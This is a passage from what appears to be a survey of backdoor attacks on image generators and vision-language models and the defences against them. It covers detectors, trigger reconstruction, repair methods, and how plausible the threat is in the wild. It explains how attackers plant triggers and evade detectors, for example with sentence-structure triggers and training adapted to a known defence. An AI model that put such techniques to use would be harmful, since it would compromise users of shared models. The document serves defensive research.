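Rewriting raises the FID by eight to ten points in most rows, but FID doesn't measure how well images match their prompts. The loss is presumably larger than the FID shows for someone who wants a particular building, a named character or a word written on a sign, because describing how these things look can't fully replace naming them.

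Combining T2IShield with PEPPER reduced the loss of image quality, probably because the combination leaves most clean prompts unchanged. For look-alike letters, the FID was about 23.5 and the attack almost never succeeded.

### When the trigger is in a picture

A detector for vision-language models can use the question as well as the picture. *Trap on Text* (AAAI 2026) relies on the fact that visual triggers make the model's answer insensitive to changes in the question's wording. Normally, a model asked about the boat in a photograph and then about the lake gives two different answers. If a patch in the photograph controls the output, the model may give the same answer to both questions.

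The Phantasia attack gets past the STRIP-P filter because its answers depend on the picture. They don't depend on the user's question, however, so changing the question should also expose the attack.

The sign should be weaker for some other attacks. A model attacked with BadVision answers questions about the false scene normally, so its answers still vary with the wording. With the mismatch trigger of Zhong and colleagues, changing one word of the question can switch the backdoor off, which makes the answer unusually sensitive to the wording.

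### Rare triggers and false alarms

Triggers would probably be far rarer in a real service than in these tests. Suppose that 100 of a million prompts contain a trigger, and that a detector is wrong about 3% of prompts both with and without one, which is roughly NDDL's error rate against STEBA. The detector would catch about 97 of the prompts with triggers and wrongly flag about 30,000 of those without.

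| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 triggered prompts | 97 | 3 |
| 999,900 clean prompts | 29,997 | 969,903 |

Only 97 of the 30,094 alarms are real, or about one in 310. In general, the share of real alarms is

p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

where p is the share of prompts with a trigger, r is the recall, and f is the share of clean prompts that the detector wrongly flags. If half of the alarms are to be real in this example, f must be about 0.01%. NaviT2I's default threshold, which should flag 11.5% of clean prompts, would produce about 115,000 false alarms.

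The published tests are too small to show whether any detector is that precise. A detector that flagged none of 1,000 clean prompts could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 false alarms per million clean prompts.

A second detector helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it had the same error rates, made its errors independently, and examined only the flagged prompts, about 94 real alarms and 900 false ones would remain. Two detectors that both rely on attention maps would probably share many mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

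If the service refused the 30,000 harmless requests it flagged, it would annoy many people, but rewriting them with PEPPER would only make some pictures less faithful to their prompts. The service could also locate the suspicious word in each flagged prompt and count how often each one appears. If the same rare character caused all 97 real alarms, it would stand out even among thousands of false alarms. A common word such as "latte" would be harder to pick out.

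### Attackers who know the detector

An attacker can download a published detector and train a backdoor to avoid it. Of the studies behind T2IShield, NaviT2I, SET, NDDL and the two rewriting methods, only the one on NaviT2I reports experiments with attackers who know the defence. (Li and colleagues list "adaptive settings" among the conditions under which SET does well, but none of their experiments includes an attacker who adapts to it.)

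Zhai and colleagues tested three ways an attacker might try to evade NaviT2I. The first spreads the trigger over several words so that no single word has much effect. NaviT2I still had an AUROC of 0.999 for a two-token trigger and 0.897 for a whole sentence, and the sentence backdoor also activated on 7% of clean prompts. The second uses a writing style as the trigger. When they used the style of the Bible, the backdoor worked only 28.5% of the time and activated on 16.3% of clean prompts, so there was no working attack to detect. The third adds a term to the attacker's training objective that keeps the changes in activation consistent, and they report that NaviT2I remained effective.

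They didn't try sentence structure as a trigger, because sentences with a particular grammar are rare in image captions. Zhang and colleagues did, with a backdoor in the text encoder, and their attack reduced NaviT2I's detection to close to chance in tests by Li and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues had designed the attack to avoid the signs that T2IShield and UFID rely on, so it is also the best available test of those two defenses against an informed attacker, and both failed it.

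NDDL hasn't been put through a comparable test, and its experiments don't include the sentence pattern. An attacker could presumably copy the idea behind Zhang and colleagues' third loss by training a predictor of normal denoising and penalising the backdoor whenever it departs from the prediction. It is unknown whether the backdoor would still work, because the denoising has to differ at some point to produce a different picture.

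Chew and colleagues say attackers are likely to respond to PEPPER with backdoors that keep working in long prompts. Triggers defined by meaning could also be a problem. If a certain combination of subject, action and scene activates the backdoor, a rewrite that preserves the scene may preserve the trigger as well.

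## Finding and removing a backdoor in the weights

Screening prompts leaves the backdoor in the model, so the operator has to keep screening for as long as the model is in use. The alternative is to work on the weights before deployment. A defender may want to determine whether the model contains a backdoor, reconstruct its trigger, or repair the model so that the trigger stops working.

To decide whether a model has a backdoor, the defender usually needs other models known to be clean, because a suspicion score is hard to interpret without clean models' scores for comparison. Reconstructing a trigger requires access to the weights and works best when the trigger is in the starting noise. Repair usually requires some clean data, plus either a suspected trigger or a clean reference model from before the tampering. Repair is mostly useful when the tampered model has also learned something worth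 keeping.

### Reconstructing a trigger in the noise

An, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Elijah*, proposed what they describe as the first method for detecting and removing backdoors in diffusion models. It uses the fact that a tampered network has to remove the trigger from the noise during generation. Given ordinary noise, the network's noise estimates average out to about zero. If the noise also contains the trigger, the average estimate shifts in the direction of the trigger. The method therefore searches for a pattern τ that minimises

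‖average of M(ε + τ, T) − λτ‖

where M is the network's estimate at the highest noise level T, ε is random noise, and λ is the size of the expected shift. The search needs no pictures, only the weights and random noise.

The defender has to guess λ, and An and colleagues use 0.5 for the standard type of diffusion model. *TERD* objects that the right value depends on the attack. It is zero for TrojDiff, and for VillanDiffusion it comes from a function that only the attacker knows. (For BadDiffusion, *TERD* gives a value of 1, but its own formula seems to give about 0.5 with the usual noise schedule. If so, the guess was right for that attack.)

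*TERD* avoids the guess by comparing two draws of noise, ε₁ and ε₂, with the same candidate trigger r added to both. It minimises

‖[F(x₁) − ε₁] − [F(x₂) − ε₂]‖ − μ‖r‖

where x₁ and x₂ are the two noisy inputs and F is the network's estimate. Suppose the noise at one pixel is 0.3 in the first draw and −0.8 in the second, and the network estimates −0.2 and −1.3. Both estimates are off by −0.5, so the difference between the errors is zero. It would also be zero if both were off by −0.9, so the defender doesn't need to know how large the shift should be. The last term, with weight μ, rewards larger patterns, because otherwise the search could settle on no trigger at all.

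The inputs should also contain a trace of the target image, which the defender has never seen. *TERD* first works at the highest noise levels, where the target image hardly matters, and substitutes random values for it to get a rough trigger. It then uses this trigger to generate an approximate target image in ten denoising steps, and uses that image to refine the trigger.

The trigger that *TERD* reconstructs is only an approximation of the attacker's, though it may be close enough to expose a backdoor. On CIFAR-10, its distance from the true BadDiffusion trigger was 20.7, compared with 32.9 for Elijah. Each trigger has 3,072 values, so *TERD*'s typical error was about 0.37 per value, compared with a standard deviation of 1 for the noise.

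### Deciding whether a model is tampered with

The search returns a pattern even for a clean model, so the defender has to judge whether the pattern is a real trigger. An and colleagues add it to many samples of random noise and compare the images the model generates from them. If the model has a backdoor, the images should resemble one another and look like real pictures instead of noise. This test fails if the attacker's target is a whole category of images instead of a single image. TrojDiff, for example, can make a trigger produce many different pictures of horses.

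*TERD* examines the pattern itself, which should be close to zero for a clean model. It measures how far each value of the pattern moves the noise away from its normal distribution, then takes the mean and variance of these distances. With standard noise, the distance for a value r is r²/2. A patch that adds 2 to ten of 100 values has a mean distance of 0.2 and a variance of 0.36. A pattern that adds 0.63 to all 100 values has the same mean but a variance of zero. A large mean suggests a trigger that covers the whole image, while a large variance suggests a patch.

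Elijah's reported accuracy depends on who ran the tests. An and colleagues tested it on 151 clean and 296 tampered models, and it classified nearly all of them correctly. *TERD*'s main comparison used 100 clean and 120 tampered models. *TERD* classified them all correctly, but Elijah's accuracy, averaged over clean and tampered models, was 76% for BadDiffusion, 50% for TrojDiff and 33% for VillanDiffusion. *TERD*'s detector was trained on tampered models with a single combination of trigger and target. If Elijah's detector was trained the same way, its training data may have had too little variety.

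The search takes much less time than training a replacement. *TERD* took between 11 and 25 minutes on one data-centre graphics card, while training the small CIFAR-10 models from scratch took between 30 and 54 hours. An attacker can try to avoid detection with a fainter trigger, and *TERD* became less accurate when the trigger had a tenth of its normal strength. But the triggered and ordinary noise then overlapped so much that the pictures the model made without the trigger became visibly worse.

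*Diff-Cleanse* assumes less about the attack's mathematics. It searches for any noise pattern that makes the model's pictures alike, and flags the model if at least half of them are nearly the same according to an image encoder. Clean models also have such patterns, but the resulting pictures are usually meaningless, such as plain black or random noise. The search therefore penalises pictures whose entropy, a measure of how varied their pixels are, is too low or too high. *Diff-Cleanse* reports close to 100% accuracy on 177 clean and 196 backdoored models.

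### Why the search doesn't carry over to words

These three methods deal with triggers in the noise. *TERD* excludes text triggers, arguing that cleaning the text encoder or having people inspect the model is an easy defence. *Diff-Cleanse* gives a similar reason. Both arguments are weaker now, because EvilEdit and BadT2I leave the text encoder untouched, and a model that swaps one object for another when the prompt contains an ordinary phrase can pass inspection for a long time.

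The technical obstacles to finding a text trigger are more serious. A noise pattern can change by tiny amounts, so the search can follow a gradient towards a better one. Words are separate entries in a vocabulary, so the search can't move gradually from "cool" to "latte". A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion ordered pairs, and a sentence-structure trigger isn't a fixed list of tokens. A defender could search among embeddings instead, but the best embedding may not correspond to anything a user can type.

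A text trigger also leaves the noise normal, so Elijah and TERD have no shift to find. Looking for pictures that are all alike doesn't help much either because, like UFID, it misses backdoors that change only part of the picture. In their benchmark, Lin and colleagues choose defences by trigger type, using Elijah for models that start from noise alone and T2IShield for text-to-image models. T2IShield gets its suspected trigger from a prompt that someone has used, so it can't begin repairing the model until the trigger appears in one.

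### Retraining and pruning a diffusion model

Once An and colleagues have a pattern τ, they retrain the model to ignore it. They keep a frozen copy of the tampered model, M_f, and adjust the weights of the working copy, M, to reduce

‖M(ε + τ) − M_f(ε)‖ + ‖M(ε) − M_f(ε)‖

The first term trains the model to respond to noise containing the trigger as the frozen copy responds to ordinary noise. The second keeps the model's response to ordinary noise unchanged. Without the frozen copy, the model could reduce the difference between the two responses by responding to ordinary noise as if it contained the trigger.

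About 20 updates stopped the attacker's real trigger from working. But when An and colleagues ran their search again, they found another pattern that produced the target image, which meant the repair had blocked only one trigger. They then added ordinary training on clean pictures, using either 10% of the original training data or pictures the tampered model had generated from clean noise. Both worked about equally well.

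With the full method, the attack success rate fell by 99% on average, and by at least 96% for every kind of model. FID rose by 3% on average, with the largest increases at 17%. The owner therefore needs no outside pictures, which is unusual among repair methods. (Training on the model's own output would be a poor way to remove a planted bias that needs no trigger, because the pictures would contain the bias.)

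An and colleagues tried to remove the backdoor from a BadDiffusion model that drew a hat when the noise contained a stop sign. After they trained the model further on 10% of the clean data, the attack still worked nearly every time, probably because clean examples never contain the trigger, so the model isn't penalised for how it responds to it. Their own method reduced the attack's success rate to zero within five passes through the data.

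*Diff-Cleanse* instead finds and deletes the channels (feature maps produced by a layer) that respond to the reconstructed trigger. Deleting 1% to 2% of all channels was usually enough to remove the backdoor. It then trains the remaining network on a small amount of clean data to recover picture quality.

Deleting whole channels matters because setting scattered individual weights to zero often let the backdoor return during later training. Presumably, further training can repair a partly damaged channel. *Diff-Cleanse* reports that its method reduces backdoor effects to nearly zero while largely preserving the quality of clean images. The method assumes that the reconstructed trigger activates the same channels as the attacker's trigger.

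### Further training on clean pairs

Further training is also the usual repair for CLIP. CleanCLIP keeps the normal comparison between pictures and captions, but also trains the model to give similar embeddings to a picture and a cropped or recoloured version of it, and to a caption and a slightly altered version of it. This ties a picture's embedding more closely to its content, and should weaken a link such as the one between a checkerboard patch and captions about basketball.

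The defender needs clean pairs but doesn't need to guess the trigger. The training therefore doesn't target the trigger directly, and an attacker who expects this kind of repair can prepare for it, as BadCLIP++ does.

Results for models that write text are just as uneven. In *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained backdoored models for two more passes through clean data. In captioning, this removed or nearly removed backdoors whose triggers were spread over the whole image, but barely affected those triggered by a small patch. When Qwen3-VL answered questions about images, five of six backdoors still worked about 90% of the time or more. The training stopped the sixth, but the model's accuracy on clean questions fell from 80% to 0.2%.

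### Restoring suspect channels

Liu and colleagues propose a repair for vision-language models that developers have adapted to a new task by training only the connector. The owner may still have access to the original connector and, if so, could restore it.

Restoring the whole original connector removes the backdoor, but also everything the connector learned for the task. In tests on Qwen3-VL, captions scored about 69 on CIDEr with the original connector and 122 to 128 with the tampered ones. The aim is therefore to restore only the parts that the backdoor relies on. The owner needs the original connector and 256 clean examples from the task, but not the trigger, the target or the poisoned data.

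The method starts from the observation that tampered connectors get worse faster than clean ones when their weights are changed. Liu and colleagues changed the weights of both by small percentages, always choosing the changes that did the most harm on clean examples. The tampered connectors' faster decline suggests that the backdoor had made them more fragile.

To find the channels responsible, they multiply the output uᵢ of each channel by

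θᵢ(1 + δᵢ)

Here δᵢ is a small disturbance of at most 1.6%, and θᵢ is a score between 0 and 1 that determines how much of the channel to keep. All the scores start at 1. The method first finds the disturbances that most increase the loss L on the clean examples, then adjusts the scores to reduce

L(with disturbance) + a·L(without disturbance) + b·Σθᵢ

where a and b are fixed weights. The last term pushes every score down, so a channel keeps a high score only if the clean task needs it. A channel that does a lot of harm when disturbed tends to end up with a low score. The method then takes the 30% of channels with the lowest scores in each layer and gives them back their original weights. The other 70% keep what they learned.

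Liu and colleagues tested six triggers:

- BadNet puts a fixed patch on the picture.
- Blended lays a faint picture of Hello Kitty over the whole image.
- ISSBA hides an invisible pattern that differs from picture to picture.
- WaNet warps the picture slightly.
- TrojVLM uses a patch and inserts the target phrase into an otherwise normal answer.
- VLOOD uses a patch and training data from a different source.

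The target was always the sentence "you have been hacked lol." The table gives the results for captions from Qwen3-VL, including a comparison in which Liu and colleagues restored the same number of randomly chosen channels.

| Trigger | Success before | After clean training | After random restoration | After selective restoration | CIDEr before / after selective restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
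| BadNet | 99.3% | 99.3% | 53.5% | 0.9% | 128.4 / 124.4 |
| Blended | 91.7% | 0.02% | 16.4% | 1.7% | 127.7 / 123.0 |
| ISSBA | 91.3% | 0% | 38.3% | 0% | 128.1 / 126.0 |
| WaNet | 95.6% | 0.06% | 47.6% | 0.04% | 121.7 / 126.1 |
| TrojVLM | 97.4% | 97.3% | 67.8% | 0.3% | 126.1 / 125.4 |
| VLOOD | 91.5% | 91.8% | 22.4% | 0% | 127.7 / 127.3 |

Selective restoration also kept the attack success rate at or below 1.7% on LLaVA-1.5 and on questions about pictures. Caption quality fell by at most about five points on Qwen3-VL, and captions from the WaNet model improved.

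Restoring random channels is also surprisingly effective. On LLaVA-1.5, it cut the success rate of BadNet attacks on captioning from 99.4% to 0.7%, slightly better than the selective method. It also produced captions with higher CIDEr scores than selective restoration for both models and all six triggers. Selective restoration is still valuable because it works every time, whereas random restoration left a third of VLOOD attacks working on LLaVA-1.5 and two thirds of TrojVLM attacks working on Qwen3-VL.

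The method also can't fix a model that already performed poorly. Before the repair, the VLOOD version of LLaVA-1.5 answered 41.6% of clean questions correctly, compared with about 74% for the other tampered versions. The repair lowered its accuracy to 26.6%.

Liu and colleagues also tried setting the selected channels to zero instead of restoring them. This removed the backdoor but lowered CIDEr to between 97 and 118, so restoration is better than pruning here, provided that the original weights are available. When they repaired only one of the connector's two groups of layers, between 31% and 98% of attacks still succeeded, so the backdoor must be spread over both.

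The researchers also tested attackers who prepared for the repair. In the hardest test, the attacker simulated the whole repair while planting the backdoor and trained the backdoor to survive it. After the real repair, the attack success rate was still at most 2.9%. This is better evidence than most defences in this field have, although the same researchers designed both the defence and the attacks.

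The repair covers only the connector, so a backdoor in the image encoder, such as BadVision, would presumably survive. If the "original" connector already contained the backdoor, the method would put it back. Liu and colleagues also used one fixed target sentence throughout, so their results don't show whether the repair would remove a backdoor like Phantasia, which makes the model answer a hidden question.

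### Filtering the data first

A developer who trains on data from untrusted sources can try to remove the poisoned samples before they do damage. BYE, a method from 2025, does this for vision-language models. According to Liu and colleagues, it uses signals from the model's attention to find suspicious samples, then separates them by clustering. It seems well suited to patch triggers, because a patch that determines the answer should attract far more attention than an ordinary corner of a photograph. A trigger based on a mismatch between question and picture isn't located in one part of the image, so it might be harder to find this way.

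Unlike repair, filtering keeps the model from ever learning the backdoor, so the developer doesn't have to work out which weights to change. But filtering, like the two-way training that weakened ToBAC, can't help someone who downloads a finished model.

### When the attack stops working

Researchers usually call a repair successful when the attack success rate is close to zero. They can measure this because they planted the backdoor, but a model's owner doesn't know the trigger. If the owner repairs the model using a reconstructed trigger, testing with that same pattern shows only that the repair worked against it. An and colleagues found a second pattern that they would have missed if they had tested only the first.

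Testing a repaired model with one trigger doesn't show whether backdoors with other triggers remain, however many pictures are tested. If none of 5,000 pictures generated with the trigger shows the target, the true success rate for that trigger is probably below 0.06%, but one model can contain many backdoors. Struppek and colleagues planted 32 in a single text encoder. A repair could reduce the success rate of one trigger to zero and leave the other 31 backdoors working.

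An owner can test the repair more rigorously by repeating the trigger search from different starting points and by training the repaired model a little further to see whether the backdoor comes back. Restoring weights from a clean copy has the advantage that it doesn't depend on having found the right trigger.

Disabling the trigger may not restore the model's original behavior. If the repair changed only the response to the trigger, the semantic drift that Chen and Zhu measured near the target would probably remain, so a tester should also check clean prompts about the suspected target.

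Developers also edit models to remove unwanted concepts, such as nudity or a particular artist's style. A separate ICML 2026 paper by Braun and colleagues shows that backdoors can undermine this removal. An edited model may therefore still produce the concept when the trigger appears, even if it never does so for ordinary requests.

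## How far the threat holds outside the laboratory

Repairing a model is only worth the trouble if somebody may have tampered with it. Researchers planted nearly all the backdoors they have measured, so the case that ordinary users are in danger depends on an argument with five premises:

1. People run weights that they got from strangers.
2. The trigger reaches the prompt or the picture.
3. The backdoor works reliably on current models.
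4. It survives fine-tuning, merging and compression.
5. It achieves something the attacker could not do with a model of their own.

A single attack has to satisfy all five conditions, but the evidence for each often comes from a different attack. For instance, a Cyrillic letter in the prompt can very reliably make the model generate an entirely different picture, but somebody has to put it there, and the user will immediately see that the picture is wrong.

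### Weights from strangers

Model weights uploaded by strangers are plentiful. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) reports over 50,000 text-to-image models on Hugging Face. On Civitai, *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) counted 232,164 uploads between November 2022 and January 2025, of which 94% were adapters and 4% were complete models. Chen and colleagues cite 868,069 adapters trained on Civitai per month, but most of those can't have been published there, since the site had only about 218,000 adapters after more than two years.

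According to Chen and colleagues, people choose adapters by their preview images, titles and ratings, and have no practical way to inspect their safety. *Learning From the Best* (2026) compared popular and unpopular models in a set of 66,909 from Hugging Face. The popular ones had longer descriptions, more code examples and more links to GitHub and to papers. This may be partly because developers write more about models that already have users, but an attacker can easily imitate all these features.

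One objection is that a site can host thousands of strangers' files while most people use a few models from well-known organisations. *Deepfakes on Demand* reports over 3 million downloads a month for the base model of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 1.1 million for FLUX.1-dev, and few strangers' uploads could come close to those figures.

Downloads are also an imperfect measure of use. *The ATOM Report* (2026), on open language models, warns that bots, automated tests and repeated downloads inflate the counts. The counts can also understate use, because a company may download a model once and run it for thousands of customers. Even so, the report found that download counts correlate strongly with the other usage data available.

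Chen and colleagues say that the most popular adapters are downloaded hundreds of thousands or even millions of times, but a targeted attack might need only one victim. It seems well established that people run strangers' weights, but much less certain how many would run a particular attacker's file.

### Getting the trigger into the prompt

*Tuning Just Enough* argues that a rare trigger can reach the prompt because users often copy prompts from untrusted sources, and because tools that improve prompts can insert odd characters. Both routes are plausible, but the paper gives no figures for how often either happens.

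People who use adapters may also be unusually willing to type strange words. Many adapters come with activation words. *What Lurks Within?* (2025), an audit of shared image models, found that these words vary widely in quality and in how well they match the adapter's sample images. A user who reads that "f10wer3" gives the best results has little reason to be suspicious. An attacker could therefore recommend the trigger in the adapter's description, if the target is subtle enough for users to overlook.

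An attacker who can change a user's prompt may not need a backdoor. A malicious prompt tool could replace "dog" with "cat", and a clean model would draw the cat. The backdoor helps only if the user checks the rewritten prompt, or if the target is something a clean model can't draw. This considerably weakens the case for invisible characters and look-alike letters as triggers.

Users will type a trigger made of ordinary words without any help, but the attacker can't choose the victims, and every activation is a chance for someone to notice. Suppose 1,000 people each make 20 pictures a day and one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger. The backdoor will activate about twice a day, but each user will see it only once every 500 days on average. A moderately rare phrase could therefore work for a long time without any one person seeing a pattern.

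An attacker can deliver the trigger more easily when a vision-language model processes other people's pictures. If a company uses such a model to screen uploads, the attacker can upload a picture that contains the trigger.

### Reliability on current models

The best comparison of methods is a benchmark that Lin and colleagues published in 2025 at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. They assessed each picture by having GPT-4o answer yes-or-no questions about its details, and they left questions about the target out of the preservation rate.

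The table gives the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its last column is the share of details that the tampered model draws correctly when there is no trigger. A copy of the benchmark's model card on AlphaNeural lists the same figures.

| Attack | Target | Attack success rate | Preservation rate | Correct on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, target prompt | Dog becomes cat | 96.8% | 5.5% | 83.4% |
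| Textual Inversion | Dog becomes cat | 88.7% | 30.3% | 84.3% |
| EvilEdit | Dog becomes cat | 61.1% | 85.3% | 83.0% |
| DreamBooth | Dog becomes cat | 51.3% | 60.2% | 70.9% |
| BadT2I | Dog becomes cat | 40.3% | 82.2% | 83.9% |
| Rickrolling, target attribute | Added style | 96.3% | 65.9% | 86.2% |
| BadT2I | Added style | 91.3% | 90.7% | 84.8% |

None of the five methods does well on both measures when it has to replace the dog. Rickrolling, the text-encoder attack by Struppek and colleagues, produces a cat nearly every time but discards the rest of the prompt. With EvilEdit and BadT2I, the other words still influence the image, which preserves the scene, but words such as "leash" also help preserve the dog.

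A high preservation rate can also mean that the backdoor did nothing, because the rate appears to cover all triggered prompts, including those where the model drew the dog as requested. A backdoor that never activated would score about 84%, the same as on clean prompts, so BadT2I's 82.2% is less impressive than it looks. The two rates together still limit how much of the rest of the prompt the successful attacks could have lost. EvilEdit's pictures are missing 14.7% of the other content overall. Even if all of that loss was in the 61.1% of pictures that show a cat, those pictures kept at least 1 − 0.147/0.611, or 76%, of the rest of the prompt. The same calculation for BadT2I gives a minimum of only 56%.

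The trade-off may be avoidable. Lin and colleagues tested the version of Rickrolling that replaces the whole prompt, and a version trained to change only the word "dog" might preserve much more of the prompt. *Tuning Just Enough* trained encoders this way for Stable Diffusion 3 and got a cat every time, but its success rate doesn't measure how much of the rest of the prompt the attack preserved.

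Style targets are easier because they don't conflict with the prompt, and BadT2I scores above 90% on both measures. The scoring method may also raise the results slightly. In one example about a cat in an orange suitcase, Lin and colleagues seem to omit the question about the suitcase's colour when the target is black and white, so the missing orange doesn't lower the attack's score.

An attack's reliability can fall sharply from one version of a model to the next. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, AlphaNeural's copy of the card lists a success rate of only 8.3% for BadT2I at replacing the dog, and 4.4% for DreamBooth. The two style attacks still succeed 95.5% and 89.8% of the time. Two of the numbers for Textual Inversion on version 2.0 are identical to those for an unrelated patch attack, which looks like a copying mistake, so these figures need some caution. BadT2I's preservation rate on version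 2.0 is 92%, so an attack can score well on that measure even when it rarely succeeds.

These results all concern models from 2022. Attacks have also worked well on a few newer open models, including Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX and Qwen3-VL, but there are far fewer independent tests of them. *Tuning Just Enough*, for example, could not compare its attack with TWIST because TWIST's code isn't public. HiDream-I1, a newer generator, has four text encoders, so results for a model with one may not apply to it.

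The old results still matter to many users. *What Lurks Within?* found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 was the most common base for adapters on Civitai, and the model's millions of monthly downloads suggest that people were still using it in 2025.

None of the studies above planted a backdoor in a closed commercial model. An outsider can't replace such a model's weights and would have to poison its training data, while an insider could do much more. Researchers can't easily test either route, so the absence of results isn't evidence that closed models are resistant.

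### Fine-tuning, merging and compression

People often change models after downloading them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) classified Hugging Face downloads by how the model was made. Fine-tuned versions of other models received 21% of downloads, versions with continued pretraining 16% and compressed ones 4%. About 7% went to models that had been through two or more rounds of changes. (Some of these changes are the original publisher's own work, such as turning a base model into a chat model, so not all of them test whether a stranger's backdoor survives.)

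Whether a backdoor survives a change to the model depends mostly on whether the change affects the weights the backdoor uses and whether the new training data contains the trigger, which clean data rarely does. EvilEdit's backdoors largely survived further training, and planted biases faded but did not disappear.

Later changes to a model can remove or weaken a backdoor. Training on clean data removed several captioning backdoors from Qwen3-VL, and PoisonLoRA became much weaker when the harmless adapter had the larger share of the merge. Most of these tests cover one change at a time, but a popular file may go through several. If fine-tuning, merging and compression each preserved 80% of the attack's remaining success, about 51% of the original success would be left after all three.

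None of these results covers compression, which usually means storing each weight with less precision. A rough calculation suggests that a backdoor would often survive it. Suppose an attacker shifts 768 weights by a tenth of a rounding step each, all in the direction that favours the target. If the input at every weight has size 1, the shifts add up to 76.8 steps. Rounding adds an error to each weight with a standard deviation of about 0.29 steps, but these errors are random and mostly cancel, so their total is typically about 0.29 × √768, or 8 steps. The backdoor's effect is nearly ten times as large as this total. Real weights and inputs are less uniform, and very coarse rounding could still break a backdoor that depends on an exact pattern.

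### What a backdoor adds

Someone who wants a model that produces harmful pictures can make one openly. *Monet* (2026) found 1,141 complete models and 22,806 adapters that their makers had openly tailored for harmful services. This is a serious objection to studies that present violent or sexual pictures as the attacker's goal, because an attacker can get such pictures from a private model without a trigger.

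A backdoor is useful when the attacker wants to affect somebody else. A private model can't put a logo into a stranger's pictures, reveal what a stranger discussed in a chat, or give a false description to someone who can't see the photograph. It also can't help an attacker whose own uploads have to pass a company's filter. PoisonLoRA can hide prohibited content behind a password, which may help get a model past a site's moderators, though there are so many openly harmful models that many people seem to manage without it.

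Even when a backdoor is feasible, the attacker often has an easier option. A prompt injection or an adversarial example can mislead a vision-language model that nobody has tampered with. A company that runs a popular image generator can make it favour a brand without a trigger. Someone who can persuade people to open a model file could put malicious code in it, which may give the attacker control of the whole computer instead of just the model's output.

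A backdoor has the clearest advantage over an adversarial pattern when the attacker wants a simple trigger that works on many inputs for a long time. An adversarial pattern has to suit the model under attack and may stop working when the owner updates that model. A backdoor such as BadVision, which sits in a shared image encoder, might also work on every product built on that encoder, though Liu and Zhang did not test it on a deployed product.

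### Cases on model-sharing sites

Attackers do put malicious code in model files. On 5 May 2026, *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) described a Hugging Face repository whose files were named as if they contained LoRA weights. When loaded, they ran commands on the computer, read sensitive files and contacted outside servers. Hugging Face had flagged the repository as unsafe, but the public could still access it. Its name included the word "test", so it may have been an experiment.

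*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* describes a file that was presented as a language model with 24 layers but was only 10.2 KB, about 30,000 times too small. It contained a program that would let someone remotely control the computer that ran it. All of Hugging Face's scanners missed the program because they couldn't read the file's archive format. The site no longer hosts the file.

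In both cases, the harm comes from ordinary software that runs when someone loads the file, whatever the user types afterwards, so neither is a backdoor in the sense used for image generators and vision-language models. This is possible because older model files often use Python's pickle format, which can contain instructions for rebuilding an object along with its data, and the loading program follows those instructions.

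Safer formats such as safetensors store only the weights and their names, shapes and types, so loading a file runs none of its contents as code. But a backdoor in the weights consists of numbers too, so these formats preserve it. They also don't protect a user who separately downloads and runs a program that defines the model's layers and contains a backdoor, such as the one by Briglia and colleagues.

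As of October 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone using a backdoor in the weights of an image generator or vision-language model against its users. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* claims that tampered models have "already happened in the wild", but its example is PoisonGPT, a language model uploaded as a demonstration. The poisoned adapters that Chen and colleagues uploaded to Civitai and Liblib were also a test.

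*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026), a study of how sites could find adapters made to produce child sexual abuse material, offers indirect evidence of how common backdoors are. It collected the descriptions and metadata of 63,288 image adapters. Of the 13,224 with detailed training records, only 22 combined a rare trigger word with regularisation (extra training that preserves the model's normal behaviour), a combination the study associates with backdoors. All 22 may be harmless, because people often use the same combination to teach a model about their own dog. The study would also miss a backdoor with a common trigger such as "cool car", and an attacker can delete the training record before uploading the file.

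The lack of confirmed cases is stronger evidence that backdoors are rare if people are likely to notice them. If N backdoors exist and each has a chance d of being found and reported, the chance of no reports at all is about e^(−N·d), which falls below 5% when N·d is more than 3. Zero reports would therefore suggest that there are probably no more than six backdoors if half of them come to light, but there could be 3,000 if only one in 1,000 does.

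The lack of cases is therefore fairly good evidence against large numbers of crude backdoors, such as popular models that generate Rick Astley when a prompt contains a common word. It is only weak evidence against a backdoor that occasionally adds a logo, or one in a private company's model. Sites that host models scan for malicious code but not for hidden behaviour in the weights.

### Provenance and signing

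A provenance record lists a model's base model, its training data, the changes people made to it, and who made them. This helps a defender find a clean earlier version, which the swap test and the best repairs require. If a dataset or encoder later turns out to have been poisoned, the record also shows which models used it.

In practice, records are often incomplete. Of the 23,947 models in *Monet*, 92% name their base model, but only 26 disclose their training datasets. People who make models for harmful services have unusually good reasons not to disclose their data, so the share that do may be higher among other models. An attacker can also leave the poisoned images out of the record.

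A model's publisher can calculate a file's hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, and sign it with a private key. A user with the matching public key can then check that the file is exactly what the publisher signed. This would expose the tampered encoder on a look-alike download page, as long as the user knows which publisher's key to expect.

A model with a valid signature can still contain a backdoor if the publisher planted one or unknowingly trained on poisoned data before signing the file. Fine-tuning, merging and compression change the file's hash, so each new version needs its own signature and a record linking it to the previous one.

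| Measure | Malicious code in a weights file | Clean file replaced by a tampered copy | Backdoor planted by the publisher | Honest publisher with poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe file format | Prevents it | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Signature from the expected publisher | Reveals code that others added | Reveals it | No effect | No effect |
| Provenance record | No direct effect | Helps find the original | Helps only if the record is honest | Helps trace the source |

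### Official guidance

NIST's 2025 taxonomy, which is voluntary guidance, sorts attacks into categories and describes defences for each. For backdoors, these include cleaning the training data, reconstructing the trigger, and inspecting and repairing the model. The taxonomy also notes that researchers designed most of these defences for image classifiers with fixed triggers. This limitation matters here because a sentence pattern or a mismatch between a question and a picture isn't a fixed trigger of that kind. As AISLE points out, OWASP, which publishes security guidance for software developers, lists supply-chain risks and the poisoning of data and models among its top ten risks for applications built on language models.

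Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act sets legal requirements for the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. It calls for measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on training data and on pre-trained components. Such components would include a tampered encoder that a developer downloaded from a public hub.

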